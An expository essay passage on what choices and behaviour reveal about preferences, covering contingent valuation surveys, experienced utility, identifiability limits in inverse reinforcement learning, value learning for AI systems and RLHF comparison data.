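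Some of this dispute began in court cases, and both sides had a stake in it. Carson and colleagues note that Exxon sponsored the 1993 conference volume, edited by Hausman, that contains much of the criticism, and that Alaska paid for their own survey. A US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow examined the objections and concluded that the surveys can provide "useful information", even about passive use, if they follow strict guidelines. Carson and colleagues say the Alaska survey had already followed most of these guidelines.

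Defenders of the method also argue that a person has no reason to exaggerate if she thinks the survey might influence the government's decision and that the government could make her pay the tax. She can then do no better than vote for the programme if she wants it at that price and against it if she doesn't. The Gulf researchers tried to encourage these beliefs by sending each household a letter from the Department of Commerce before the interview. But the argument doesn't help with people who have no preference to report.

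The Gulf survey's results counter part of Hausman's criticism. Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax more people voted to prevent the longer list of damage. But the longer list raised the average by only $17, from $136 to $153. Economic theory doesn't determine how large the increase should have been, so the two sides can interpret this figure differently. The survey's consistency also doesn't rule out exaggeration. If everyone voted as though the programme were worth twice its true value to them, the votes would still follow the same pattern, but the estimate would be double the true value.

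*From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argues only that the debate is still open and that dismissing the surveys is unwarranted. This seems reasonable for the largest surveys, though their exact figures are less reliable than their general conclusion that many people would pay something. Ignoring the answers also has a drawback, because a court that then counts only recreation has in effect decided that $K$ is zero.

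Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider replacing such surveys with measurements of experienced utility. They argue that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to and underestimate how well they will adapt to change, so an interview about an oil spill may inflate the value they put on the damage. Measuring experience avoids this problem, but it would probably miss most non-use value. Someone in Ohio who hasn't thought about Prince William Sound since the interview feels no worse for the oil there. She has lost almost nothing if all that matters is how her life feels, but she may have lost a good deal if the standard is what she cares about.

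### Whether choice leaves anything out

Gul and Pesendorfer would not accept that either kind of evidence reveals something economics has missed. *The Case for Mindless Economics* defines economic welfare by choice, so an option is better for a person if she would choose it over the alternative. On this definition, the students who repeated the long trial got the better option, and the discomfort meter can't show otherwise because it measures something other than choice.

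This position is consistent, and it stops economists from overruling people because of a theory about what is good for them. It also implies that the left-hand toaster is as good for the amnesiac as the right. A defender could say that the amnesiac would choose differently if someone told him about the shock. He surely would, but only because the shock hurts. This defence also replaces the choices he makes with the ones he would make if he knew more, and an observer has to decide what he should know.

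Those who treat reports of feeling as evidence have to show that the reports measure something. Kahneman and colleagues compare pain with loudness and warmth, which are also private but which people report in an orderly way as the stimulus changes. In the colonoscopy study, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients minute by minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. The observer could apparently detect a fair amount of how the procedure felt, though this may be easier with pain than with a feeling like contentment.

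Even a perfect measure of feeling might not capture everything people want. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked both questions about each pair. The answers usually agreed, but there were systematic exceptions. Concerns such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain them. Bad forecasts can't easily account for these exceptions, because the same person made both judgements with the same expectations. People probably sometimes choose an option knowing that they expect another to make them happier. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this, and recommend experienced utility only where someone has already judged that feelings are what matter.

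In a later study (2014), Benjamin and colleagues surveyed American medical students who had just ranked hospital residencies for the national matching programme, so this time the choices were real. The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between job features, such as prestige, than their predictions of their own happiness did. Their predictions of life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to those in the rankings than predicted happiness did, even when the researchers added up happiness over time.

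Reports of feeling have a clear advantage over choices because people can give them about circumstances they never chose. A woman can say how she feels when ill and when well. But illness may change how she uses the rating scale, so that she gives a 6 to a day she would once have given a 4. Kahneman and colleagues assume that the scale stays the same, but accept that this assumption is likely to fail when situations differ radically. They put more trust in the neutral point between good and bad, which they think feels the same in any situation. So if she reports feeling bad when ill and good when well, we can be fairly confident that she feels better when well. If she reports a 4 when well and a 6 when ill, she may be happier when ill, or she may have come to expect less of a good day.

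## What inverse reinforcement learning leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) relies on behaviour alone, without asking the agent how anything feels. Watching an agent over many steps does reveal things that separate purchases don't. For example, someone who gets up to switch on a heater shows that she expects to want warmth later. But indifference and unchosen circumstances still cause the same difficulties, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined.

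### Why a constant reward fits any behaviour

Total indifference can explain anything an agent does, just as it can explain any record of purchases. If every step earns the same reward, every policy is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the general problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

They also proved exactly which reward functions are in this set, at least for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ list the reward in each state. Let $P_\pi$ contain the transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the probabilities when it always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

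$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The condition therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under any other. With a constant reward, all states have the same value, so the left-hand side is zero and every policy satisfies the condition.

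Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because an indifferent agent may do anything in those too. They add that no method can be sure of recognising total indifference without misjudging other agents. If an indifferent agent happens to behave just like one that cares, a method that judges the first correctly will misjudge the second. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only with agents that care about something. They also treat the reward's zero and unit as arbitrary, as they are for utilities inferred from gambles.

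Even then, many reward functions usually remain. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a small example with a discount factor of 0.9, in which an agent crosses a grid of white and shaded cells to an exit. If $w_0$ is the reward in a white cell and $w_1$ the reward in a shaded one, the agent's policy is optimal exactly when

$$w_0 \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0.$$

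Neither reward can be positive, because the agent would then avoid the exit to keep collecting it. A shaded cell must be at least about two and a half times as bad as a white one. White and shaded rewards of −1 and −3 fit, as do −1 and −300, or 0 and 0. These inequalities describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour and the observer's model of the agent.

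Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function in the set that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) similarly recommends maximising the difference in reward between the observed policy and a poor one, such as acting at random. Both methods steer away from constant rewards because the observer has decided in advance to look for a reward function under which the agent's actions matter. Either method will therefore tend to find strong preferences in an agent that has none.

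Partial indifference can also limit what an observer learns from an agent's choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents that always act optimally but may have several equally good actions in some states. If such an agent takes each of its best actions some of the time, an observer who sees its whole policy can work out which actions are optimal. If it breaks ties in any other way, such as always taking the first of two equally good actions, the observer may not be able to. The planner had the same problem when Ben named the south end of the street without caring where the bus stopped.

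### What noisy choice adds

Many IRL methods apply the formula for noisy choice from the peanut example to long-run values. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the values of two actions, and $p$ is the probability of taking the first, the formula implies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$, the noise level, is the inverse of the earlier $\beta$. As in the example of the stone, an observer who assumes this model can rule out total indifference unless the agent takes every action equally often. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this doesn't depend on the exact formula. Other mathematical terms that reward an agent for spreading its choices also stop a constant reward from explaining everything.

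Choices reveal only the gap in value between options divided by the noise level. Suppose someone chooses tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so tea may be better by 1 with a noise level of 1, or better by 10 with a noise level of 10. An even split fits a person who likes both equally, whatever the noise level. It also fits, almost exactly, a person who prefers tea by 10 but has a noise level of 1,000. That person would choose tea 50.25% of the time, and an observer would need well over 100,000 choices to distinguish this from an even split.

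Observers usually deal with this by assuming a noise level. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent's noise is the same in every state, an observer who assumes the wrong level will still rank all policies correctly for that environment. If the noise varies from state to state, the ranking may be wrong, but the observer will still identify the best policy as long as the agent takes its best actions most often in every state. A wrong noise level does affect comparisons between people, because if an observer assumes that two people are equally noisy, the more erratic one will seem to care less.

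The observer also cannot tell why a person's choices vary. In dynamic discrete choice models, her tastes fluctuate and she always takes what she likes best at the time. In IRL, her tastes are fixed and she chooses partly at random. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both models predict exactly the same behaviour. If someone chooses tea half the time and coffee the other half, the observer therefore cannot tell whether she has a strong preference each time or is always indifferent.

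### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

A different source of ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the noise level. Take any function $F$ that assigns a number to each state, and add

$$F(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[F(s')]$$

to the reward in state $s$, where $s'$ is the next state. This is called potential shaping. An agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on collects an extra

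$$\big(F(s_0) - \gamma F(s_1)\big) + \gamma\big(F(s_1) - \gamma F(s_2)\big) + \dots = F(s_0).$$

Everything after the first term cancels. The agent's total goes up by $F(s_0)$ whatever it does, so its behaviour stays the same.

*Reward Shaping* traces this result to Evan Porteus in 1975. Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada proved it again in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a partial converse, that any other addition to the reward could change which policy is best in some environment. An observer who knows the environment may therefore find other additions that leave the best policy there unchanged.

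For noisy agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found exactly how much is left open. Suppose an observer knows the environment, the discount factor, the noise level and the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of every action in every state. Then every reward function that fits has the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a],$$

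where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward function, and $v(s)$ is then how valuable it is for the agent to be in state $s$. Behaviour fixes the first term and leaves $v$ completely free.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which is $n$ too few to determine the rewards. In a room that is either warm or cold, with a switch that the occupant can press or leave alone, the observer has to find four rewards from two independent probabilities.

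### An agent with no influence

Now suppose that none of the agent's actions affects what happens next, so that the transition probabilities are the same for every action. Let $u(s)$ be any reward that depends only on the state, and let $F(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from $u$, starting in state $s$. That total consists of the reward now plus the discounted total from the next step on:

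$$F(s) = u(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[F(s')], \quad \text{so} \quad u(s) = F(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[F(s')].$$

The right-hand side is potential shaping applied to a reward of zero. An agent that cares about its state as much as $u$ implies will therefore behave exactly like one that doesn't care at all. This calculation works only if the agent is powerless, because otherwise the expected value of $F(s')$ would depend on the agent's action, and $u$ would have to depend on that action too.

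Suppose a woman lives in a room that is warm or cold at each step with probability ½, whatever she does. Her discount factor is 0.9, a warm step is worth 0 and a cold step is worth −10. On average she loses 5 per step, which adds up to $-5/(1-0.9) = -50$. Her expected totals are

$$F(\text{warm}) = 0 + 0.9 \times (-50) = -45, \qquad F(\text{cold}) = -10 + 0.9 \times (-50) = -55.$$

Working backwards from these totals recovers the rewards, which are $-45 - 0.9 \times (-50) = 0$ in the warm state and $-55 - 0.9 \times (-50) = -10$ in the cold state. The same calculation works if a cold step is worth +10 or −10,000, so her behaviour can't show whether she suffers in the cold, enjoys it or doesn't notice it. She may still put on a jumper whenever the room is cold, but that reveals only a conditional preference.

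An agent's choices can leave part of its utility undetermined even when it has some influence over the world. A farmer, for example, can influence her crops but not the weather. Any reward that depends only on the weather is a shaping of zero, because the weather takes the same course whatever she does. Her work may therefore reveal in detail how she wants to farm in the rain without revealing whether rain makes her miserable.

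The robot would learn as little about Alice's preferences from dust on her vase as from the oxygen in the air. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* notes that dust gathers under most reward functions.

### What a heater reveals

Put a heater in the woman's room. Using it has a cost of $c$ and makes the next step warm for certain. If she doesn't use it, the next step is warm with probability ½, as before. Let $G$ be the gap between her reward in a warm step and in a cold one. The heater raises the chance of a warm next step by ½, and she discounts the next step by 0.9, so it is worth using when

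$$c < 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times G = 0.45\,G.$$

(Later steps don't come into it, because the temperature at one step has no effect on the next.)

If she uses the heater at a cost of 3, the gap must be at least $3/0.45 \approx 6.7$. If she leaves it off at a cost of 5, the gap must be at most $5/0.45 \approx 11.1$. The feasible set now contains every gap between these two numbers, including the true gap of 10. It excludes zero, because someone who didn't mind the cold wouldn't pay 3 to avoid it. The known cost serves a similar purpose to Savage's small bonus, since her using a free heater would also be consistent with total indifference.

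If she chooses noisily, known costs can reveal the noise level too. Suppose she uses the heater 82% of the time at a cost of 3 and 38% of the time at a cost of 5. The logarithms of the odds are about 1.5 and −0.5, so

$$\frac{0.45\,G - 3}{\lambda} = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.45\,G - 5}{\lambda} = -0.5.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\lambda = 1$, so $G = 10$. This assumes she is equally noisy at both costs.

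It also assumes that the observer knows the whole cost, including whether she minds pressing the switch. An observer who knows the noise level but not the cost could reach a different conclusion. For her behaviour at a cost of 3, setting $v$ to zero in both states in the formula from Cao and colleagues gives a reward of $\log 0.82 \approx -0.2$ for pressing the switch and $\log 0.18 \approx -1.7$ for sitting still, whether the room is warm or cold. Under these rewards, she prefers pressing the switch to sitting still and doesn't care about the temperature. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect make $v$ constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

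Both reward functions predict her behaviour perfectly as long as the heater works. If it breaks and she knows it, she will press the switch only about 5% of the time if she wants warmth, since pressing still lowers her reward by 3, but 82% of the time if she likes pressing it.

### States the agent never visits

So far the observer has seen what the woman does in every state, but real records usually cover only some states. Amin and Singh extend the feasible set to this case by keeping a reward function if the missing parts of the policy can be filled in some way that makes the whole policy optimal under that reward function. The missing data can enlarge the set but never shrink it.

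How much an observer can learn about a state the agent never visits depends on why the agent never went there. Suppose the woman's room has no heater but has a door to a sauna, where she could spend the next step without penalty before returning. If she stays in the room, she can expect −5 from that step. If she is a perfect optimiser and never goes to the sauna, a step there must be worth −5 or less to her. The observer can't tell how much less, because her choice sets an upper limit on the sauna's value but no lower one. If there is no door, her staying in the room sets no upper limit either, so the observer learns nothing about the sauna's value to her.

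In theory, noise solves the first problem, because a noisy agent eventually tries every action. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer watches long enough to see every action in every state. But if a step in the sauna is worth −25 to the woman and her noise level is 1, she will choose it over staying in the room about once in 66 million times. An observer who watches for less than several lifetimes will probably still know only an upper limit on the step's value.

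An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the reward of some states, even though the agent has been in them. Cao and colleagues give the example of a state that the agent leaves at once and can never return to. Adding any amount to its reward doesn't change anything the agent does. If the woman came in from a street that she will never see again, her behaviour in the room can't show how unpleasant the street was.

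A short record can also be as informative as a complete one. In the grid of white and shaded cells, a single walk from the top right cell would have given the same inequalities as the whole policy. But an agent's starting point is often due to chance, and the observer may not be able to choose it.

### Watching the agent in several environments

When an agent's behavior in one environment fits several reward functions, the observer can watch it in another. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, $y$, and pass through $y$ when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ is also rewarding. In another, the agent goes to $y$ instead of $x$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$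 is at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

They also ask what an experimenter could learn with complete control over where each action leads. The method has two stages.

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The better state of each pair goes through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. A second tournament finds the worst state.
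2. In each remaining state, the agent can stay there for good or take a gamble between the best and the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches from one to the other.

The second stage uses the same method that gave coffee a utility of 0.7. With 100 states, the two tournaments take seven rounds each, and another seven rounds of gambles determine every reward to within 1% of the distance between worst and best. About 21 experiments are therefore enough to find the whole reward function, apart from its zero and unit, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

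Few experimenters have such powers, so Amin and Singh also study one who can only build walls. In their simulation, the agent lived on a grid of 100 squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried a standard IRL method in 100 mazes, using one maze at a time. Even in the best attempt, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They also prove that an experimenter who can use several mazes, and always picks the one with the largest guaranteed reduction in the feasible set, needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

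Cao and colleagues show that an observer can often identify the reward up to a constant by watching one noisy agent in two environments, or two noisy agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. The pair must meet a condition they call value-distinguishing, which roughly means that any change in how the agents value the different states would be noticeable in at least one of the two cases.

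The heater shows how this works. Suppose the woman dislikes pressing the switch by an unknown amount $k$, on top of the price of using the heater. The highest price she will pay is then $0.45\,G - k$. If this is 3.5, the gap might be 10 and the dislike 1, or the gap might be 20 and the dislike 5.5. Now replace the heater with a weaker one that makes the next step warm with probability ¾. The highest price she will pay for this one is $0.225\,G - k$, and the observer finds that it is 1.25. Subtracting gives

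$$0.225\,G = 3.5 - 1.25 = 2.25,$$

so the gap is 10 and the dislike is 1.

A second person with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5 would pay up to $0.25\,G - k = 1.5$ for the original heater, which again gives a gap of 10. But if her discount factor were 0.88, the two people's highest prices would be 3.5 and 3.4, and an error of 0.1 in either one would change the estimated gap by 10. Cao and colleagues warn that such sensitivity to small errors will often matter in practice.

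A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the woman will leave the room after a known number of steps, and the temperature won't matter to her after that. At her last choice, the heater can no longer help her, so that choice reveals only her dislike of the switch. Her choice one step earlier also reveals how much she wants a warm step. Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and its actions make enough difference to how long it spends in each state.

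None of this helps with the powerless woman, whose actions in a room without a heater don't affect how long she spends in the cold. Adding more powerless people with different discount factors doesn't change that. The observer still can't detect any value she puts on warmth, so the theorem's condition fails. To detect it, the observer has to give her some influence over the temperature, which is then no longer an unchosen circumstance.

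An observer could give her a heater for a week, work out the gap, and assume it was the same before. This is probably reasonable for temperature. But all these theorems assume the agent's rewards are the same in every environment. Kőszegi and Rabin's examples of envy and temptation showed that people can feel differently about a situation when they have a choice about it. Someone may well mind the cold more when she knows she could have done something about it.

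### Assuming more about the reward

An observer who can't change the environment can still narrow the feasible set by making an assumption about the reward, commonly that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues prove that this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead. The powerless woman's case doesn't meet this condition either.

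They also show how an observer can test the assumption, because many policies don't fit any reward of this kind. To pass the test, the woman in the room with the heater would have to use it equally often in warm steps and cold ones. But she would also pass if she disliked pressing the switch by the same amount every time. The assumption would then be false, and the observer wouldn't find out.

Economists often assume instead that the observer knows the reward for one action, the anchor, in every state. Kang associates this assumption with a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. It determines $v$, and therefore all the other rewards. The assumption makes sense for a firm that can close down, because a closed firm earns nothing whatever the state of the market. For the woman, the natural anchor would be sitting still, but setting its reward to zero in both the warm room and the cold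 one assumes that she doesn't mind the cold.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter. In each row, the observer knows that the woman will pay at most 3.5 for the original heater. The true gap is 10, and her true dislike of pressing the switch is 1.

| What the observer adds | Inferred gap between warm and cold | Inferred dislike of pressing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that only the temperature and the price matter | 7.8 | 0 |
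| Assumes that sitting still is always worth 0 | 0 | −3.5 (she enjoys it) |
| Watches her with the weaker heater too | 10 | 1 |

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the full set of rewards that fit a policy and narrows it by assuming that the reward is sparse (mostly zero) or that a few underlying patterns account for it. These assumptions can be sensible for an agent with a single goal, but sparsity doesn't decide between the first two rows of the table, because each needs two non-zero rewards out of four. For the powerless woman, the sparsest reward that fits is zero everywhere, so the observer would conclude from her inability to do anything about the cold that she doesn't mind it.

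### Using an inferred reward in a new environment

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent follows the standard noisy model, all the reward functions that fit its policy rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. An observer who only wants to know how to act in the agent's place can therefore safely use any of them. In the room without a heater, for instance, it doesn't matter whether cold steps are worth −10 or +10, because no policy can affect them.

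This guarantee fails when the environment changes. For rewards that can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, Skalse and Abate prove that if even one transition probability is different, the feasible set contains two reward functions that rank policies in the new environment as differently as any two can. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no effect on the environment, in which case the discount factor doesn't affect what the agent should do.

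A small change in the environment can cause large errors, because the feasible set puts no limit on the gap by which the change is multiplied. Suppose the woman's room has two chairs, and someone moves a vent so that sitting in the left one makes the next step warm with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50. Her behaviour before the change was consistent with any gap, including 2,000 and −2,000. If the gap is 2,000, she should be willing to give up as much as $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 2{,}000 = 18$ units of reward to sit on the left, and if it is −2,000, she should be willing to give up the same amount to avoid sitting there.

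These are worst cases. An observer who rules out implausible values, such as a gap of 2,000 for a slightly chilly room, will make smaller errors. But ruling them out requires general knowledge about people and cold rooms, because the woman's own behaviour doesn't support a smaller gap over a larger one.

Other kinds of evidence can also narrow the set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) compares what different data sources reveal about a reward function, and explains why combining them can remove ambiguity that each would leave on its own. If the woman said she would rather have a warm week than a cold one, her answer would rule out every reward function in which she likes the cold, which no amount of watching her in a room without a heater could do.

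## What the gaps mean for AI systems that learn human values

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the inference. Such a system may control circumstances that people never could. Not knowing whether rain makes the farmer miserable matters little while nothing can stop the rain, but it matters once a system can. Similarly, a machine that could heat the powerless woman's room would have to decide whether to do so, although her behaviour doesn't show how she feels about the cold.

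In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls a wider version of this the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to act on. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in the bedroom, but values not having one there. The problem gets worse as the system gets more powerful. Software that picks the next song on a playlist needs only information about musical taste, and can get much of it from other listeners. A system that could cause or prevent an unprecedented catastrophe would also need information about how people value that outcome, which nobody has had occasion to reveal through their choices.

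### Deciding without knowing the harm

The woman who buys soup and bread loses $L$ from being ill, and her purchases don't reveal how large $L$ is. Suppose a machine could prevent the illness, but doing so would cause a loss of 50 in the same units, and $L$ might be 0, 5 or 500. A decision's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best decision for the true value of $L$.

| Harm from the illness, $L$ | Regret if the machine prevents it | Regret if the machine does nothing |
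|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 450 |

If the machine assumes that $L$ is 0, it does nothing. A designer could build in this assumption by accident, for instance by looking for the sparsest reward function. If the machine gives the three values equal probability, the average harm is about 168, so it should prevent the illness. If it has no probabilities and minimizes the worst possible regret, it should also prevent the illness, because the worst regret is 50 if it acts and 450 if it doesn't.

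This last rule is close to one that Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend. They object that most existing methods take an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one, without estimating how badly this could turn out. If $\ell(r, x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward function is $r$, they choose the decision that achieves

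$$\min_x \max_{r} \ell(r, x),$$

where $r$ ranges over the feasible set. They use the worst case because they have no probabilities for the reward functions in the set. They call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the data for the task. In the example it is 50, or 45 if the machine can randomise, since preventing the illness with probability 0.9 keeps the expected regret at 45 or less for every value of $L$. The best answer also depends on the task. If the machine had to report a single figure for $L$, the safest would be 250, which can't be wrong by more than 250, though it isn't one of the three candidates.

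Both arguments for prevention depend on the list of candidates. An $L$ of −500, meaning she enjoys being ill, would also fit her purchases. With this value added, the average harm is about 1, and preventing the illness could cause a regret of 550, so both rules now favour doing nothing. Most people would leave −500 off the list because of what they know about illness in general. Lazzati and Metelli keep the worst case finite by assuming that every reward is between 0 and 1. For a real person, such a limit is an assumption about how bad an illness can be compared with going without soup.

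More evidence helps if it bears on $L$. Lazzati and Metelli keep only the reward functions that fit every piece of evidence. If the woman said truthfully that she would give up 100 to avoid the illness, 500 would be the only one of the original three values to remain.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

So far the observer has known how the woman's wants lead to her purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her biases as well as her good sense. A pair is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if

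$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They assume that the observer already knows the environment and her whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. This planner fits her behaviour when paired with any $R$, including a reward of zero everywhere.

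Suppose a woman switches the heater on whenever the room is cold and sits still whenever it is warm. The table shows five pairs compatible with her behavior and what each would imply for a machine that could take over the heating.

| How she plans | What she wants | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly | Warmth | Keep the room warm |
| Does the same whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
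| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does in each state | Let her carry on, at any temperature |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does | Stop her from acting as she does |
| As badly as possible | Cold | Keep the room cold |

Watching her in more environments can't rule out any of these pairs, because each can be extended to fit whatever she does there. The ambiguities that Amin and Singh studied are easier to reduce, because their agent always acts optimally. If the observer has to infer the planner as well, even an employee who never joins her firm's pension plan is hard to interpret. She may plan well and not want to save, or she may want to save but procrastinate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

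They also show how badly a machine could do if it knew nothing about the planner. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The reason is that a policy can't do well under both $R$ and $-R$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under $R$. Its regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to

$$\big(\max V - V(\pi)\big) + \big(V(\pi) - \min V\big) = \max V - \min V,$$

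which is the largest regret that any policy could have under $R$. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of this or more.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simpler theories doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

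Suppose the shortest description of the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy. If this instruction takes 20 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 980 bits, because the pair and the instruction together would then describe the policy in under 1,000. One compatible pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy. If the instructions for building this pair from the policy also take 20 bits, the pair takes at most 1,020 bits, which is within 40 bits of the shortest possible. The same argument applies to the two pairs in which she looks only at immediate reward.

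Simplicity also fails to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any pair adds only two minus signs to the pair's description.

The remaining step is to argue that the true pair is longer than these degenerate ones. A pair that matches our judgements about a person has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy doesn't determine these details, because people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. In another, some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after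 hearing an argument.

This step is weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Another objection is that the length of a description depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They reply that in any reasonable language, operations such as applying a planner or adding a minus sign will be short, but nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. (The theorems also cover only what follows from behaviour and the environment, so they leave open how much an observer could learn from the way a brain produces the behaviour.)

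People easily infer what others want from their behavior, even though the problem is impossible in theory. Nobody watching the woman thinks that she wants to be cold but is bad at achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and roughly how rational they are. They don't think observation alone could supply these assumptions, but they hope a few minimal ones would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

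Later work has mostly tried to improve the planner. Skalse and Abate report that experiments by Chan and others (2021) confirmed that the wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Researchers have added particular biases to the standard model, such as giving extra weight to the near future. In 2019, Shah and others tried to learn the planner and the reward function from data in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so they study how much error each standard model can tolerate. Their approach seems more useful for an engineer than the impossibility theorem, which doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong planner from an absurd one.

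### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn what people want from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgments and then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

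Both normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is the formula for noisy choice applied to a menu of two. If response $y$ has reward $r(y)$ and response $y'$ has reward $r(y')$, an annotator prefers $y$ with probability

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \quad \text{where } d = r(y) - r(y').$$

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the developers have fixed the planner in advance and left only the reward function to learn.

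An annotator who must choose one of two responses can't report that they are tied or that she can't compare them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split between the responses could therefore come from three very different groups of annotators, and that some extra questions would distinguish these groups.

| What lies behind the even split | How often the same person gives two different answers when asked twice | How often people decline to choose if they can |
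|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and each picks at random | 50% | 100% |

A developer would want to treat these groups differently, perhaps averaging out the first group's answers, giving each half of the second group what it prefers, and asking the third group for more information. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule based only on ordinary comparisons did little better than chance at choosing among these actions, while one that also used repeated questions and the option of declining usually chose correctly.

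Real groups will be mixtures, and we can measure how much of the disagreement is persistent by repeating questions. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this amount is twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree with each other and how often one annotator disagrees with herself. If two annotators disagree 50% of the time and one annotator changes her answer 20% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.6, where 1 means that everyone has a fixed preference.

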